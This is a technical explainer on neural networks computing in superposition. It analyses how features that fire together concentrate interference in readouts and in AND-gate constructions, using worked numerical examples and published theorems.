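# Interference from features that fire together when neural networks compute in superposition

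## What is computation in superposition, and why is interference expected to cancel?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called its activations. Researchers who study what trained networks compute describe this vector in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a sentence is a question or that an image contains a wheel. Most of the features discussed here are boolean, meaning on or off. On the usual account, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are on.

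A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network can use these directions to represent m > d features, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and recover them. When each feature was rarely on, the networks represented more features than the layer had dimensions. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more new features than it has neurons (the units that each produce one activation) and spreads the results over neurons that many features share.

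Because the features' directions are not quite at right angles, each active feature adds error to the estimates of the others. Most theory treats these errors as random, so the positive and negative ones should largely cancel. That expectation comes from a short calculation that relies on an assumption about which features are active together.

### Signal and interference

Write φᵢ for the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and bᵢ for the feature's value, 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The activation vector is then

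a = b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ + … + bₘφₘ.

A later layer has no direct access to the values bᵢ. It can, however, take a weighted sum of the activations, known as a readout. If r is the vector of weights for feature i, multiplying out gives

r · a = (r · φᵢ) bᵢ + Σ (r · φⱼ) bⱼ, where the sum runs over all features j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Each r · φⱼ is the overlap between the readout and another feature's direction, and it contributes to the interference only when feature j is on. The simplest readout is the feature's own direction, r = φᵢ, which makes the signal exactly bᵢ.

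*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120° apart, so every pair has an overlap of −½. The readouts are below, with a calculated row added to the survey's example for the case where two features are on.

| Features on | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
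|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a feature counts as on when its readout exceeds ½. The margin, the distance between a readout's correct value and the threshold, is then ½. A single active feature causes no errors, because it adds −½ to the other two readouts and so moves them away from the threshold. When two features are active, each lowers the other's readout by ½, the whole margin, which leaves both exactly on the threshold. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero and the activations match those of an empty input, so no decoding method can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a small number k of the m features are on at once.

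### The square-root rule

Overlaps of ½ arise because the plane has only two dimensions. In many dimensions, even randomly drawn directions typically overlap much less. If we rotate the space so that the readout direction lies along the first axis, its overlap with another random direction is that direction's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, and it is as likely to be positive as negative.

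When k other features are on, the interference is the sum of k overlaps. Squaring that sum gives the squares of the k overlaps, which average 1/d each, plus products of different overlaps, which average zero because their signs are unrelated. The mean square is therefore k/d, and the typical size of the interference is √(k/d). The sum behaves like a random walk, in which k steps in random directions typically end about √k steps from the start. The argument appears in this form in *Some costs of superposition*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum. The post originally used √(8 ln m / d), a worst-case figure, as the typical overlap, and a commenter corrected it to 1/√d.

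As an illustration not taken from any source, suppose d = 1,000 and k = 10. A typical overlap is then 0.03, and typical interference is 0.1, a fifth of the margin. But all the readouts have to be right at once, and the largest of many errors is well above the typical one. If m errors follow a bell curve, the largest averages less than √(2 ln m) times the typical size, which is 4.8 times for m = 100,000. The worst readout is therefore off by less than 0.48 on average, just inside the margin of 0.5. So a thousand dimensions can represent a hundred thousand features with ten on at once, and a typical input will still produce no mistakes.

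Three assumptions went into the rule:

- Few features are on. At k = d/4 the typical interference already equals the margin.
- The overlaps have unrelated signs, which is what removes the products from the squared sum. Without this, the safe figure is the ceiling that Shi and colleagues give, k times the largest overlap.
- The choice of active features is independent of the directions.

The derivation treats the directions as independent of which features are active. It averages over random draws of the directions, but a finished network has one fixed set. For a given group of active features, the interference in a given readout is therefore the same every time the group fires, and it looks random only across many different groups. The rule describes a typical input if the groups that actually occur have overlaps representative of all possible groups, which the geometry does not ensure.

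There is some evidence that superposition in language models is not random. Gong, Lai and colleagues conclude this in *Signal in the Noise*, where they report that the odd combinations of features found in these models transfer across architectures and training regimes. Their finding concerns how models represent features. It does not show whether the overlaps among features that fire together tend to share a sign, which cancellation depends on.

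### A bound on every input or a small loss on average

How much interference is too much? The literature has two standards. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a strict one. They count features as ε-linearly represented if each has a readout rᵢ such that

|rᵢ · a(x) − fᵢ(x)| < ε for every feature i and every allowed input x,

where fᵢ(x) is the true value of the feature on that input. In their setting an input is allowed when at most k features are on. If ε is below ½, a threshold at ½ recovers every feature without a single mistake, and at least ½ − ε of the margin remains. A weaker condition would ask only that some threshold separate "on" from "off", but it permits a margin so thin that a slight disturbance in a later step erases it.

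Elhage and colleagues trained their networks to minimise an average error, the mean squared difference between true and recovered values, with extra weight on features they had marked as important. In the basic experiments, each feature was on independently with the same small probability p. An average weights each input by how often it occurs. The probability that a particular k of the m features are on and the rest are off is pᵏ(1−p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, so as p shrinks, inputs with at most one feature on come to dominate the loss. Interference is easy to deal with on those inputs because a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes negative interference.

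The same network can meet one standard and fail the other. Shi and colleagues consider two features in a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so the activation is b₁ − b₂. The decoder uses one ReLU to read the positive part as feature 1 and another to read the negative part as feature 2. Both readouts are exact unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both readouts are 0. If the features are independent and each is on with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs. When p is 0.01, that is one input in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The scheme fails the ε standard if the allowed inputs include the one with both features on, because both readouts are then wrong by 1.

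Correlation between features changes the average error even if the weights stay the same. If the two features always fired together, the decoder would be wrong on every input that contains either. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is on and the other off, from simultaneous interference, where both are on. For independent features, the first occurs at a rate proportional to p and the second at a rate proportional to p². The paper therefore treats simultaneous interference as a non-issue for features that are rare and uncorrelated, though rarity alone would not be enough. An ε guarantee, by contrast, holds for every allowed input, however often it occurs. Correlation can push the error above ε only by producing inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as those with more than k features on.

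### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the network has only had to store features, in the sense that values go into shared dimensions and come back out. Computation asks for values that were not there before. The standard test case is the AND of two boolean features x and y, and a single neuron can compute it:

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1).

The sum inside the brackets is 1 when both features are on and 0 or −1 otherwise. With one neuron per gate, computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. In networks that compute in superposition, each neuron serves many gates. The central theoretical example is the universal AND network of Hänni and colleagues, which makes the AND of every pair readable with far fewer neurons than pairs.

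In a gate, interference enters before the nonlinearity. An ε guarantee on the readouts of x and y still keeps the gate's output within 2ε of the correct value, because a ReLU never enlarges an error. But positive and negative interference may no longer cancel. When x is on and y is off, the sum inside the brackets should be 0, exactly at the corner of the ReLU, so the ReLU removes negative interference and lets positive interference through. If the interference is bell-shaped with typical size σ, the neuron's output averages about 0.4σ instead of 0 (a calculation from the formula above, not a published result), and averaging over many such neurons does not remove this error. A more negative constant inside the brackets would reduce the error but also shrink the output when both features are on, a trade-off that Shi and colleagues describe for stored features.

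Gates also produce more active features than they receive. When k inputs are on, k(k−1)/2 pairs are on, and each active gate disturbs the readouts of the others. Hänni and colleagues therefore bound the output interference of one of their gate constructions by √(k²/d), up to logarithmic factors, instead of √(k/d). Interference among the outputs can thus grow in proportion to k even when the signs are unrelated. In the example with d = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 45 active pairs, for which the square-root rule gives 0.21 instead of 0.1.

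In a network with several layers, errors also carry over from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, analyses a way to pack many small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Overlap between active circuits produces an error that follows the square-root rule, assuming activity in different circuits is uncorrelated. A larger error appears from the second layer on, when errors from the previous layer pass through the weights of circuits that should be idle. If each circuit has width w and k circuits are active at once, a network of width d can hold an estimated maximum of about d²/(k²w²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. By comparison, the number of features that a layer of width d could store without computing on them grows exponentially with d.

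Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, find a similar gap by counting parameters instead of tracking errors. As Shi and colleagues restate the result, a network of width d, with fixed depth and numerical precision, can produce at most on the order of d²/log d outputs if it must be able to compute any task in a certain family of ANDs. A network built for one particular task may exceed that limit. Still, two different arguments put the capacity for computation near the square of the width, far below the capacity for storage, so conclusions about stored features may not hold for gates.

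Assuming that features fire independently keeps these estimates tractable, because the probability of any firing pattern is then the product of single-feature probabilities, and k alone can represent the whole distribution. Features in text are unlikely to fire independently. A passage about a trial, for example, activates features for judges, statutes, verdicts and formal language together, and Elhage and colleagues note that many real-world features are correlated or anticorrelated.

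## What changes when features fire together?

Features such as those for judges, statutes and verdicts form a co-firing cluster, meaning they are on together far more often than they would be if they were independent. Their contributions to another feature's readout may then add up to a larger error, whereas contributions from independent features would mostly cancel. Even if the cluster's contributions cancel as well as theory predicts, the remaining error falls on the same readouts every time the cluster fires.

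### Variance and covariance

Take the readout of one feature and write oⱼ for its overlap with the direction of another feature j. The interference in that readout is the sum of oⱼbⱼ over all the other features. Its variance is its average squared distance from its own mean. Multiplying out the square and averaging over inputs gives

Var(interference) = Σ oⱼ² Var(bⱼ) + Σ oⱼ oₗ Cov(bⱼ, bₗ).

The first sum runs over features, and the second over ordered pairs of different features, so each pair counts twice. For a boolean feature that is on with probability p, the variance Var(bⱼ) is p(1 − p). The covariance of two features is the probability that both are on minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero when they fire independently and positive when they fire together more often than chance. Shi and colleagues write the same relation for all linear readouts of stored features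 at once, using the full covariance matrix.

The first sum depends only on the sizes of the overlaps. The second sum is large only if the features fire together, since otherwise the covariances vanish, and if their overlaps tend to match in sign, since otherwise positive and negative products cancel. Correlation can even reduce interference. If a readout has an overlap of +0.03 with one feature and −0.03 with another that always fires with it, the two contributions cancel on every input.

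Neuroscientists use the same kind of formula for signals read from groups of neurons, where correlation can also make the readout more or less precise. *Decorrelation of neural-network activity by inhibitory feedback* (2012) describes correlated firing that makes a readout less precise, leaving noise even in large populations. *Constructing precisely computing networks with biophysical spiking neurons* (2014) describes a model network whose coordinated firing lowers the variance of the decoded signal.

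### A cluster of 20 features

Suppose a network has d = 1,000 dimensions and a cluster of 20 features, each of which is on in 1% of inputs. All numbers for this cluster are illustrative calculations, not taken from a published source. A typical overlap is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. For simplicity, we assume that all 20 features' overlaps with a certain readout are exactly this size and can differ only in sign.

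When all 20 features fire, overlaps with random signs typically shift the readout by √20 × 0.032 = 0.14, as the square-root rule predicts. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the shift is 20 × 0.032 = 0.63. This exceeds the 0.5 margin, so a feature that is off reads as on if the shared sign is positive.

Each feature has a firing variance of 0.0099, so the first sum in the variance formula is 20 × 0.001 × 0.0099, or about 0.0002. If the 20 features fire as a block, always all on or all off, each of the 380 ordered pairs also has a covariance of 0.0099. With aligned signs, the second sum is then 19 times the first, and the total variance rises to about 0.004.

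| How the 20 features fire | Signs of the overlaps | Variance over all inputs | How often interference exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| independently | random | 0.0002 | practically never |
| independently | aligned | 0.0002 | practically never |
| as a block | random | 0.0002 on average | in 1% of inputs, for about 1 readout in 5,000 |
| as a block | aligned | 0.004 | in 1% of inputs, if the shared sign is positive |

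Aligned overlaps do almost no harm when features fire independently, because enough of them are almost never on together. The interference exceeds 0.5 only when at least 16 of the 20 features are on. If each fires independently on 1% of inputs, four or more are on in about 4 inputs per 100,000, and 16 or more in about 5 inputs per 10²⁹. When the features fire as a block, all 20 are on in 1 input per 100. The average number of cluster features on is 0.2 in both cases, so that average can't be used to tell them apart.

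Making features rarer helps much less when they fire together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that the benefit of representing a feature shrinks in proportion to p, the probability that it fires. Two independent features fire together with probability p², so as p falls, the harm from their interference becomes negligible compared with the benefit. If two features always fire together, the harm shrinks no faster than the benefit.

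### The same average error in different places

When signs are random, correlation between the 20 features does not change the mean squared error averaged over random dictionaries, where a dictionary is the full set of feature directions. This is because the product of two unrelated overlaps averages zero, and multiplying it by a covariance of any size leaves that average at zero.

However, errors with the same mean square can differ in size and frequency. With independent firing, at least one of the 20 features is on in about 18% of inputs, and the interference is then usually about 0.03. With block firing, interference occurs in only 1% of inputs but has a typical size of 0.14. The mean square is 0.0002 in both cases, so a squared-error loss doesn't distinguish them, but a readout with a threshold is more at risk from the rare, larger errors.

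Averaging over dictionaries also hides the fact that, in a finished network, the cluster causes the same interference every time it fires. Suppose 10,000 features outside the cluster are all off. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for random Gaussian directions, once the activation vector is fixed, the readouts of inactive features are independent draws from a bell curve, provided the choice of active features does not depend on the directions. Here the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the chance of a readout above the threshold of 0.5 is about 1 in 5,000. About two of the 10,000 readouts therefore exceed the threshold, and the same ones do so every time the cluster fires.

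Suppose instead that a new random group of 20 features fired each time on the same 1% of inputs. Each group would still cause about two failures, but in different readouts, so any one readout would fail on about two inputs per million. With the fixed cluster, the same two readouts fail on 1% of inputs, and the cluster never causes the other 9,998 to fail.

The concentration matters to any later layer that uses one of those two readouts. If the readout's feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the cluster, about half of the inputs on which the feature reads as on are false alarms, compared with about one in 5,000 with the changing groups.

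Interference with stored features causes more errors when gates compute on those features. Li and colleagues study AND gates that add the readouts of two features and switch on when the sum exceeds 3/2. In the example, 200,000 such gates pair one of the 20 active features with one of the 10,000 inactive ones. The correct sum is 1, so each gate should stay off, but interference from the two readouts has a typical size of 0.2. About 1,100 of these gates would wrongly switch on, and in a fixed network the same 1,100 would do so each time the cluster fired.

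Gate errors also come in groups within a single input, because a badly disturbed readout affects every gate that uses it. Li and colleagues show that this can make the average number of errors misleading. In one of their simulations, with an astronomically large number of features, every gate was correct in all 4,096 random draws of the directions and active features. Yet the expected number of wrong gates, which they calculated exactly, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because extremely rare draws produce enormous numbers of errors at once. Their active features are uniformly random, so the errors are grouped because gates share readouts, not because features fire together. A cluster of features that fire together would also make errors repeat from one input to the next.

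### Between random and aligned signs

The signs are unlikely to all align by chance. The probability that 20 unrelated overlaps are all positive is about one in a million. But partial alignment can also do harm, and the arrangement of the cluster's own directions can cause alignment.

When the block fires, it adds the sum of its 20 directions, s, to the activations. Every other readout responds as it would to a single feature with direction s. For readouts unrelated to the cluster, typical interference is the length of s divided by √d. If the 20 directions are mutually perpendicular, s has length √20 and typical interference is again 0.14. If every pair has an overlap of c, the squared length of s is 20 + 380c. With c = 0.1, typical interference rises to 0.24, and the number of failing readouts rises from about 2 to about 190 in 10,000. If all 20 directions coincided, typical interference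 would reach 0.63, the value for aligned signs.

A small component shared by the feature directions therefore matters far more than the individual overlaps suggest. Such a component is plausible, since Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, cite studies of language models in which the directions of related features cluster together instead of keeping as far apart as possible. A cluster need not be harmful, because when its features fire together, the overlaps between their directions can support their own readouts. The longer sum of these directions doesn't give unrelated readouts the same benefit.

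### What a constant bias can remove

The usual remedy for small interference is a negative bias, a constant added to a neuron's input before the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found such biases in their trained networks. Prieto and colleagues describe a balance for sparse, weakly correlated features in which almost no interference gets through on average and the true signal stays close to 1.

When the features in a cluster fire together and all overlap positively with an inactive feature, their interference adds up instead of cancelling. The inactive feature's readout is 0 on the 99% of inputs where the cluster is off and 0.63 on the 1% where it is on. Subtracting a constant lowers both readouts equally, so the gap of 0.63 remains. The constant that minimises the mean squared error is the mean interference, 0.0063, and subtracting it reduces that error by only 1%.

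A larger constant can still prevent wrong answers in this case. Subtracting 0.32 would leave an error of −0.32 when the cluster is off and about +0.32 when it is on, both within the margin. But every input would then have an error, including the 99% that had none, and the remaining margin would be 0.18. If a second cluster has overlaps of the opposite sign with the same readout, interference ranges from −0.63 to +0.63, and no constant can keep the largest error below 0.63.

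The choice of bias does matter when firing is uniformly random. For the AND gates of Li and colleagues, the best common threshold can reduce the width needed for error-free output by up to a factor of four, compared with a threshold of 3/2. Below this reduced width, the network almost always makes an error, whatever common threshold and weighting of the two readouts a designer chooses, even after seeing the readouts.

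### Why training can remove a repeated error

To remove the cluster's error without disturbing other inputs, the correction has to appear only when the cluster fires. The weights of the readout can supply it. When the cluster fires, it adds s to the activations, and a readout r receives the error r · s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For the squared error (r · s)², this means subtracting a multiple of s from r. Every later firing adds the same s, so the corrections all point the same way and accumulate. They lead towards

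r′ = r − ((r · s)/(s · s)) s,

for which r′ · s = 0.

The change is small. If the cluster's directions are mutually perpendicular, correcting one of the two failing readouts, with an error of 0.5, subtracts 0.025 from each of the 20 overlaps so that they sum to zero. The readout's response to its own feature falls only from 1 to 0.9875, or to 0.98 in the aligned case. The feature directions don't change, because the readout no longer has to equal its feature's direction. Shi and colleagues call such a readout untied.

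When features fire independently, training has no fixed pattern of interference to correct. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 10,000, and each group adds a different sum to the activations. A correction for one group does almost nothing for most of the others. To remove every possible error, a readout would need zero overlap with all the other features. If the directions of those other features span the whole space, the only such readout has all its weights at zero, so it cannot detect its own feature either.

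Shi and colleagues show that if m uncorrelated features with equal variance are stored in d dimensions, even the best linear readouts leave a total squared error of at least (m − d) times the variance of one feature. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is 90% of the total variance. A ReLU can do much better on sparse inputs by filtering the interference that linear readouts leave.

The number of distinct recurring patterns limits the linear correction. Each cluster imposes one condition on a readout, r · s = 0. A readout with d weights can generally satisfy up to d − 1 such conditions and still respond to its own feature. If all 10,000 features came in 500 blocks of 20, the inputs would vary in only 500 independent ways, and 1,000 dimensions would be enough to read every feature exactly. Prieto and colleagues state the general condition for a linear autoencoder, a network that passes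 its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder can reconstruct every feature with no interference on the inactive ones if the rank of the features' covariance matrix (the number of independent ways in which they vary) is at most d.

This solution depends on the correlations staying as they were in training. Prieto and colleagues note that when the correlations differ on new inputs, interference no longer lines up properly with the signal. In the example with 500 blocks, the smallest autoencoder uses 500 dimensions and reads each feature as the average of its block. It would read a feature that fired alone as 0.05, and so miss it. Features that always fire together carry no more information than a single feature, so perfect blocks are the easiest case. In real clusters, only some of the features fire at a time, in varying combinations, and the more combinations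 occur, the closer the problem comes to the one with no fixed target.

By this argument, a correction that uses few resources exists and reduces squared error, but a given network may not learn it. A cluster that fires in 1% of inputs contributes to the loss only in those inputs, and the weights needed for its correction are also used for other computations. An untrained network whose weights come from a random construction keeps its recurring errors.

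### Features that exclude one another

Now suppose the features are negatively correlated, so that at most one of the 20 can be on at a time, with each still on in 1% of inputs. Exactly one feature is then on in 20% of inputs, and none in the rest. Interference from the cluster never exceeds a single overlap, 0.03, even with aligned signs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives n-grams (fixed sequences of words or word fragments) as an example of mutually exclusive features, and describes them as well suited to superposition for this reason.

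Mutual exclusion has only a modest effect on variance, however, because rare independent features hardly ever fire together anyway. Two mutually exclusive features have a covariance of −p², here −0.0001, while two that always fire together have a covariance of +0.0099, which is 99 times as large in magnitude. With aligned signs, exclusion lowers the variance from 0.0002 to 0.00016, whereas block firing raises it to 0.004.

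## Where do the gate constructions rely on how inputs co-occur?

An ε guarantee holds for every allowed input, so correlations between features can break it only by producing inputs that are not allowed. Hänni and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their universal AND network when at most k features are on at once. Some of the paper's other theorems give weaker guarantees. All of these results concern computing with features rather than storing them, and they apply to networks whose weights are constructed rather than trained.

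### How random connections compute every AND

In the simplest version, the m inputs are not in superposition, so each arrives free of interference. The layer has d neurons. Each neuron connects to each input with probability p, independently of all other connections. A connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's output is therefore

ReLU(number of active inputs it connects to − 1),

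which stays at 0 until at least two of its inputs are on.

For the gate x AND y, about p²d neurons connect to both x and y, and the readout is the average output of those neurons. If x and y are the only active inputs, each of these neurons outputs 2 − 1 = 1, so the readout is 1. If only x or only y is active, the readout is 0.

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, with p = 0.05. Each of the 499,500 gates then has 25 neurons on average, and each neuron belongs to about 1,250 gates. The numbers for this network are illustrative calculations, not published results.

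### What other active inputs add

Other active inputs also reach the gate's neurons. A neuron in the gate's group that connects to N of them outputs N + 1 when x and y are both on, N when only one is on, and ReLU(N − 1) when neither is on. With n other inputs on, N averages np, so the average readout is 1 + np when x and y are both on and np when only one is. When neither is on, it is np − 1 + (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n²p²/2 when np is small.

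| Other inputs on | Neither x nor y on | One on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

None of these contributions is negative, so they don't cancel. When one input is on, the interference grows in proportion to n even if the inputs fire independently. The construction keeps the interference small by making connections rare.

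Because the sparsity limit allows at most k inputs to be on at once, the average error for a gate with one input on is at most (k − 1)p, so p has to be well below ε/k. But if p is too small, some gates have no neurons. Holding kp at ε requires a width of about k²/ε² times the number of neurons per gate, and the factor k² is part of the extra width needed to cover every input. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each gate about log⁴m neurons. For fixed k and ε, the width then grows only as a power of log m, but the power is large enough to matter in practice. By this formula, with natural logarithms, a million inputs with k = 10 and ε = 0.25 would need about 58 million neurons, which is more than the number of inputs but far fewer than the 500 billion pairs.

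### Correlation within the limit

Individual gates vary around the averages in the table. When five inputs are on in the network with 10,000 neurons, 4,975 gates have exactly one input on, and their readouts average 0.2. If each gate has exactly 25 neurons, about one of these gates in 700 by chance shares enough of them with the other four active inputs to push its readout above ½. About seven gates are therefore wrong, and they are the same seven every time those five inputs fire.

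The theorem rules out such gates by requiring more neurons. When x is on and y is off, each other active input z adds to the error the share of the gate's neurons that connect to z. If no share exceeds τ, the error is at most (k − 1)τ. This bound depends only on the weights and k, not on the probability that inputs fire. The shares average p, but with 25 neurons per gate, the largest share among about half a billion combinations of a gate and a third input is around 0.44. One active input with that share nearly uses up the margin. With log⁴m neurons per gate and a large enough width, all the shares are small.

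The paper's formal argument reaches the same conclusion by counting inputs. For any given input, randomly drawn connections fail with negligible probability, meaning one that eventually falls below every power of 1/m. At most about mᵏ inputs have k or fewer features on. For fixed k this is a power of m, so the probability of failing on at least one of them also tends to zero, and some choice of connections works for all of them. With slightly stronger assumptions, the argument extends to k growing as a power of log m.

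So if k is 10, ten features that fire together on half of all inputs are as safe as ten that almost never fire together.

### When a cluster exceeds the limit

Correlation can, however, change how often an input is allowed. Suppose each of the 1,000 features is on in 0.5% of inputs, so an average input has five on. If the features fire independently, 20 or more are on in about three inputs per 10 million. If they instead form 50 independent blocks of 20 features that always fire together, 20 or more are on in 22% of inputs.

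When a single block fires, 190 gates should switch on, and their readouts average 1.9. Another 19,600 gates pair a feature in the block with one outside it. Their readouts should be 0 but average 0.95, and nearly all exceed ½. About 15% of the 479,710 gates with neither input on also exceed ½. In total, around 90,000 gates give the wrong answer, while 190 correctly switch on.

A fixed threshold fails here even though the readouts still contain the information needed to compute the AND. With 20 other features on, a gate's readout averages 1.0 when one of its inputs is on and 2.0 when both are. A threshold of 1.5 would separate most of these cases but miss a true AND with few other features on, which reads between 1 and 1.2. The threshold has to rise with the number of active features. One extra neuron connected to every input could count them, and a later layer could subtract p times that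 count from each readout. This would remove the average error but leave the variation between gates. With 25 neurons per gate, about 1% of the gates with one input on would still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The construction by Hänni and colleagues includes no such correction.

Gates with more inputs reach the limit with fewer active features. The paper extends the network to ANDs of n features by changing the bias to −n + 1 and raising p to log²m/d^(1/n), because at any given p, fewer neurons connect to all n inputs as n grows. For 10,000 neurons to again provide 25 for each gate, p must be about 0.136 for ANDs of three features, instead of 0.05 for ANDs of two. When two of the three inputs are on, four other active features add 0.54 on average, which exceeds the threshold of ½. The same four add 0.2 on average to a gate with two inputs.

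### When the inputs are in superposition too

In a deeper network, the inputs to a layer of gates usually share dimensions themselves. For m features, the width needed to compute every AND in this case grows as m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract, but as √m according to the theorem in the main text, both up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, ignoring those factors, the widths are 10,000 and 1,000.

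An estimate of the interference supports the larger figure for constructions of this type. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions and the layer has d neurons. Each neuron connects to about pm inputs and can read them by using the sum of their directions as its weights. An active feature outside this group adds pm overlaps, each about 1/√d in size. If their signs are unrelated, k active features add about √(kpm/d) in total. With p close to 1/√d, this stays below 1 only if m is less than about d^(3/2)/k, so d must be at least (km)^(2/3). If m were as large as d², the interference would far exceed the bias of −1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives the equivalent figure for the paper's deep circuits, which are about d^(3/2) wide in a network of width d. It contrasts this with the nearly quadratic capacity that Adler and Shavit obtain by applying a threshold after every stage.

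The estimate assumes that the errors have unrelated signs, and clusters could violate that assumption. In the appendix, Hänni and colleagues make the errors cancel without relying on the inputs. They construct a network for a chosen set of gates, about as many as there are features, and give its connections random signs. If a neuron connects to 400 features and a cluster shifts every one of their readouts by +0.01, unsigned connections would add up to an error of 4. With random signs, the typical error is 0.2. Because the cancellation comes from the weights, it works for any pattern of input errors, as long as the signs were drawn independently of that pattern.

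The gate constructions still depend on how inputs co-occur, because the theorem assumes that every incoming readout is within a set distance of its correct value. In the cluster of 20 features described earlier, overlaps of 0.1 between the members' directions raised typical interference from 0.14 to 0.24. If the theorem allows errors of at most 0.2, it no longer covers many of the inputs on which this cluster fires.

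### Guarantees that leave out some inputs

For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues prove a weaker result (Theorem 8). A network of width about m^(2/3)k² can reproduce a circuit with m features per layer, using two network layers per circuit layer, one of them to correct errors. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit has at most k active features. The counting argument that covers every input works when k is fixed, but the appendix also lets k grow as a power of m. In that case, the number of possible inputs grows faster than any power of m, so a negligible chance of failure on each input no longer adds up to a negligible total.

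The fraction counts every possible input equally, however often it occurs. If 10,000 features are divided into 500 blocks of 20 and one block fires at a time, only 500 of the 4 × 10⁶¹ possible groups of 20 features ever occur. The theorem would still hold if all 500 were among the exempted inputs.

This is unlikely if the weights are random, because the paper also guarantees a negligible chance of failure on any single input chosen independently of the weights, even by an adversary. For 500 blocks fixed in advance, the chance that at least one fails is at most 500 times as large, which is still negligible. The exemption becomes a serious problem when the weights and the clusters are related, as they are in a trained network, because training adjusts the weights to the inputs that occur. This could make failures on common clusters rarer or more frequent, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

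A guarantee averaged over random networks has a similar gap. Li and colleagues give each AND gate its own output unit and ask how wide the shared vector must be for every gate to be correct. They draw the active group uniformly at random, but by symmetry any group of k features chosen independently of the directions has the same chance of success, so clustering doesn't change the average success rate. In one simulated setting, with 1,024 active features and a tuned threshold, every gate was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, or 97.3%. If 500 fixed clusters shared one such network, we would expect about 14 of them to cause at least one error every time they fired. If the active features can depend on the directions, even the average guarantee fails, and the required width rises from the order of k log m to k² log m when k is small relative to m.

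### Gates from random weights

Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer can make every AND readable without designed connections. In Theorems 3 and 14, the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and there is no bias. The readout for the AND of x and y adds the outputs of neurons that respond to x and y with the same sign, subtracts the rest, and multiplies the result by a fixed factor.

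Suppose x and y are both on and each adds either +1 or −1 to a neuron's input, while the other active features add z. The four combinations of signs give inputs of z + 2, z, z and z − 2. The readout adds the neuron outputs for the first and last combinations and subtracts those for the middle two. When z = 0, the ReLU outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the total is 2. When z = 5, they are 7, 5, 5 and 3, so the total is 0. Only neurons where the other features nearly cancel, leaving z close to 0, contribute to the signal. If only x is on, the sign assigned to y doesn't affect a neuron's output, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average.

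Shi and colleagues use this result to warn researchers who study trained models. A probe, a readout fitted to a network's activations, can find an AND even in random activations, so its success does not show that later layers use the AND.

The theorem bounds the error by the largest of three quantities, up to logarithmic factors:

- kμ, where μ is the largest overlap between two feature directions.
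- √k times the error in the input readouts.
- √(k/d), the square-root rule.

The last of these seems too small when k grows. A direct estimate of the variation across neurons gives about 2.8k/√d, because the signal shrinks as 1/√k. The steps of the published proof also give k/√d if the final division accounts for this shrinkage. For fixed k, the difference is only a constant factor.

The term kμ grows linearly with k and arises even when both inputs of a gate are off. If the directions of x and y have a positive overlap c, neurons respond to them with the same sign slightly more than half the time. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the neurons the readout adds outweigh those it subtracts. The resulting error is about c times the squared length of the activation vector (again a calculation, not a published result). If ten other, mutually perpendicular features are on and c = 0.1, the gate's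 readout is about 1, as if both of its inputs were on.

Extra width solves this problem for random directions, whose overlaps shrink as 1/√d. With a million dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.001, and ten active features produce an error of 0.01. But if the directions in a cluster share a component, their overlap of 0.1 need not shrink as the network grows. The theorem still holds, but its bound is too large to guarantee anything about the gates.

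### Padding inputs to a common length

The random-weight theorem also assumes that all activation vectors have nearly the same length, because the readout's scaling factor is fixed while the signal of a true AND is inversely proportional to the vector's length. The signal weakens with length because it comes from neurons where the other active features nearly cancel, and there are fewer of these neurons when the vector is longer.

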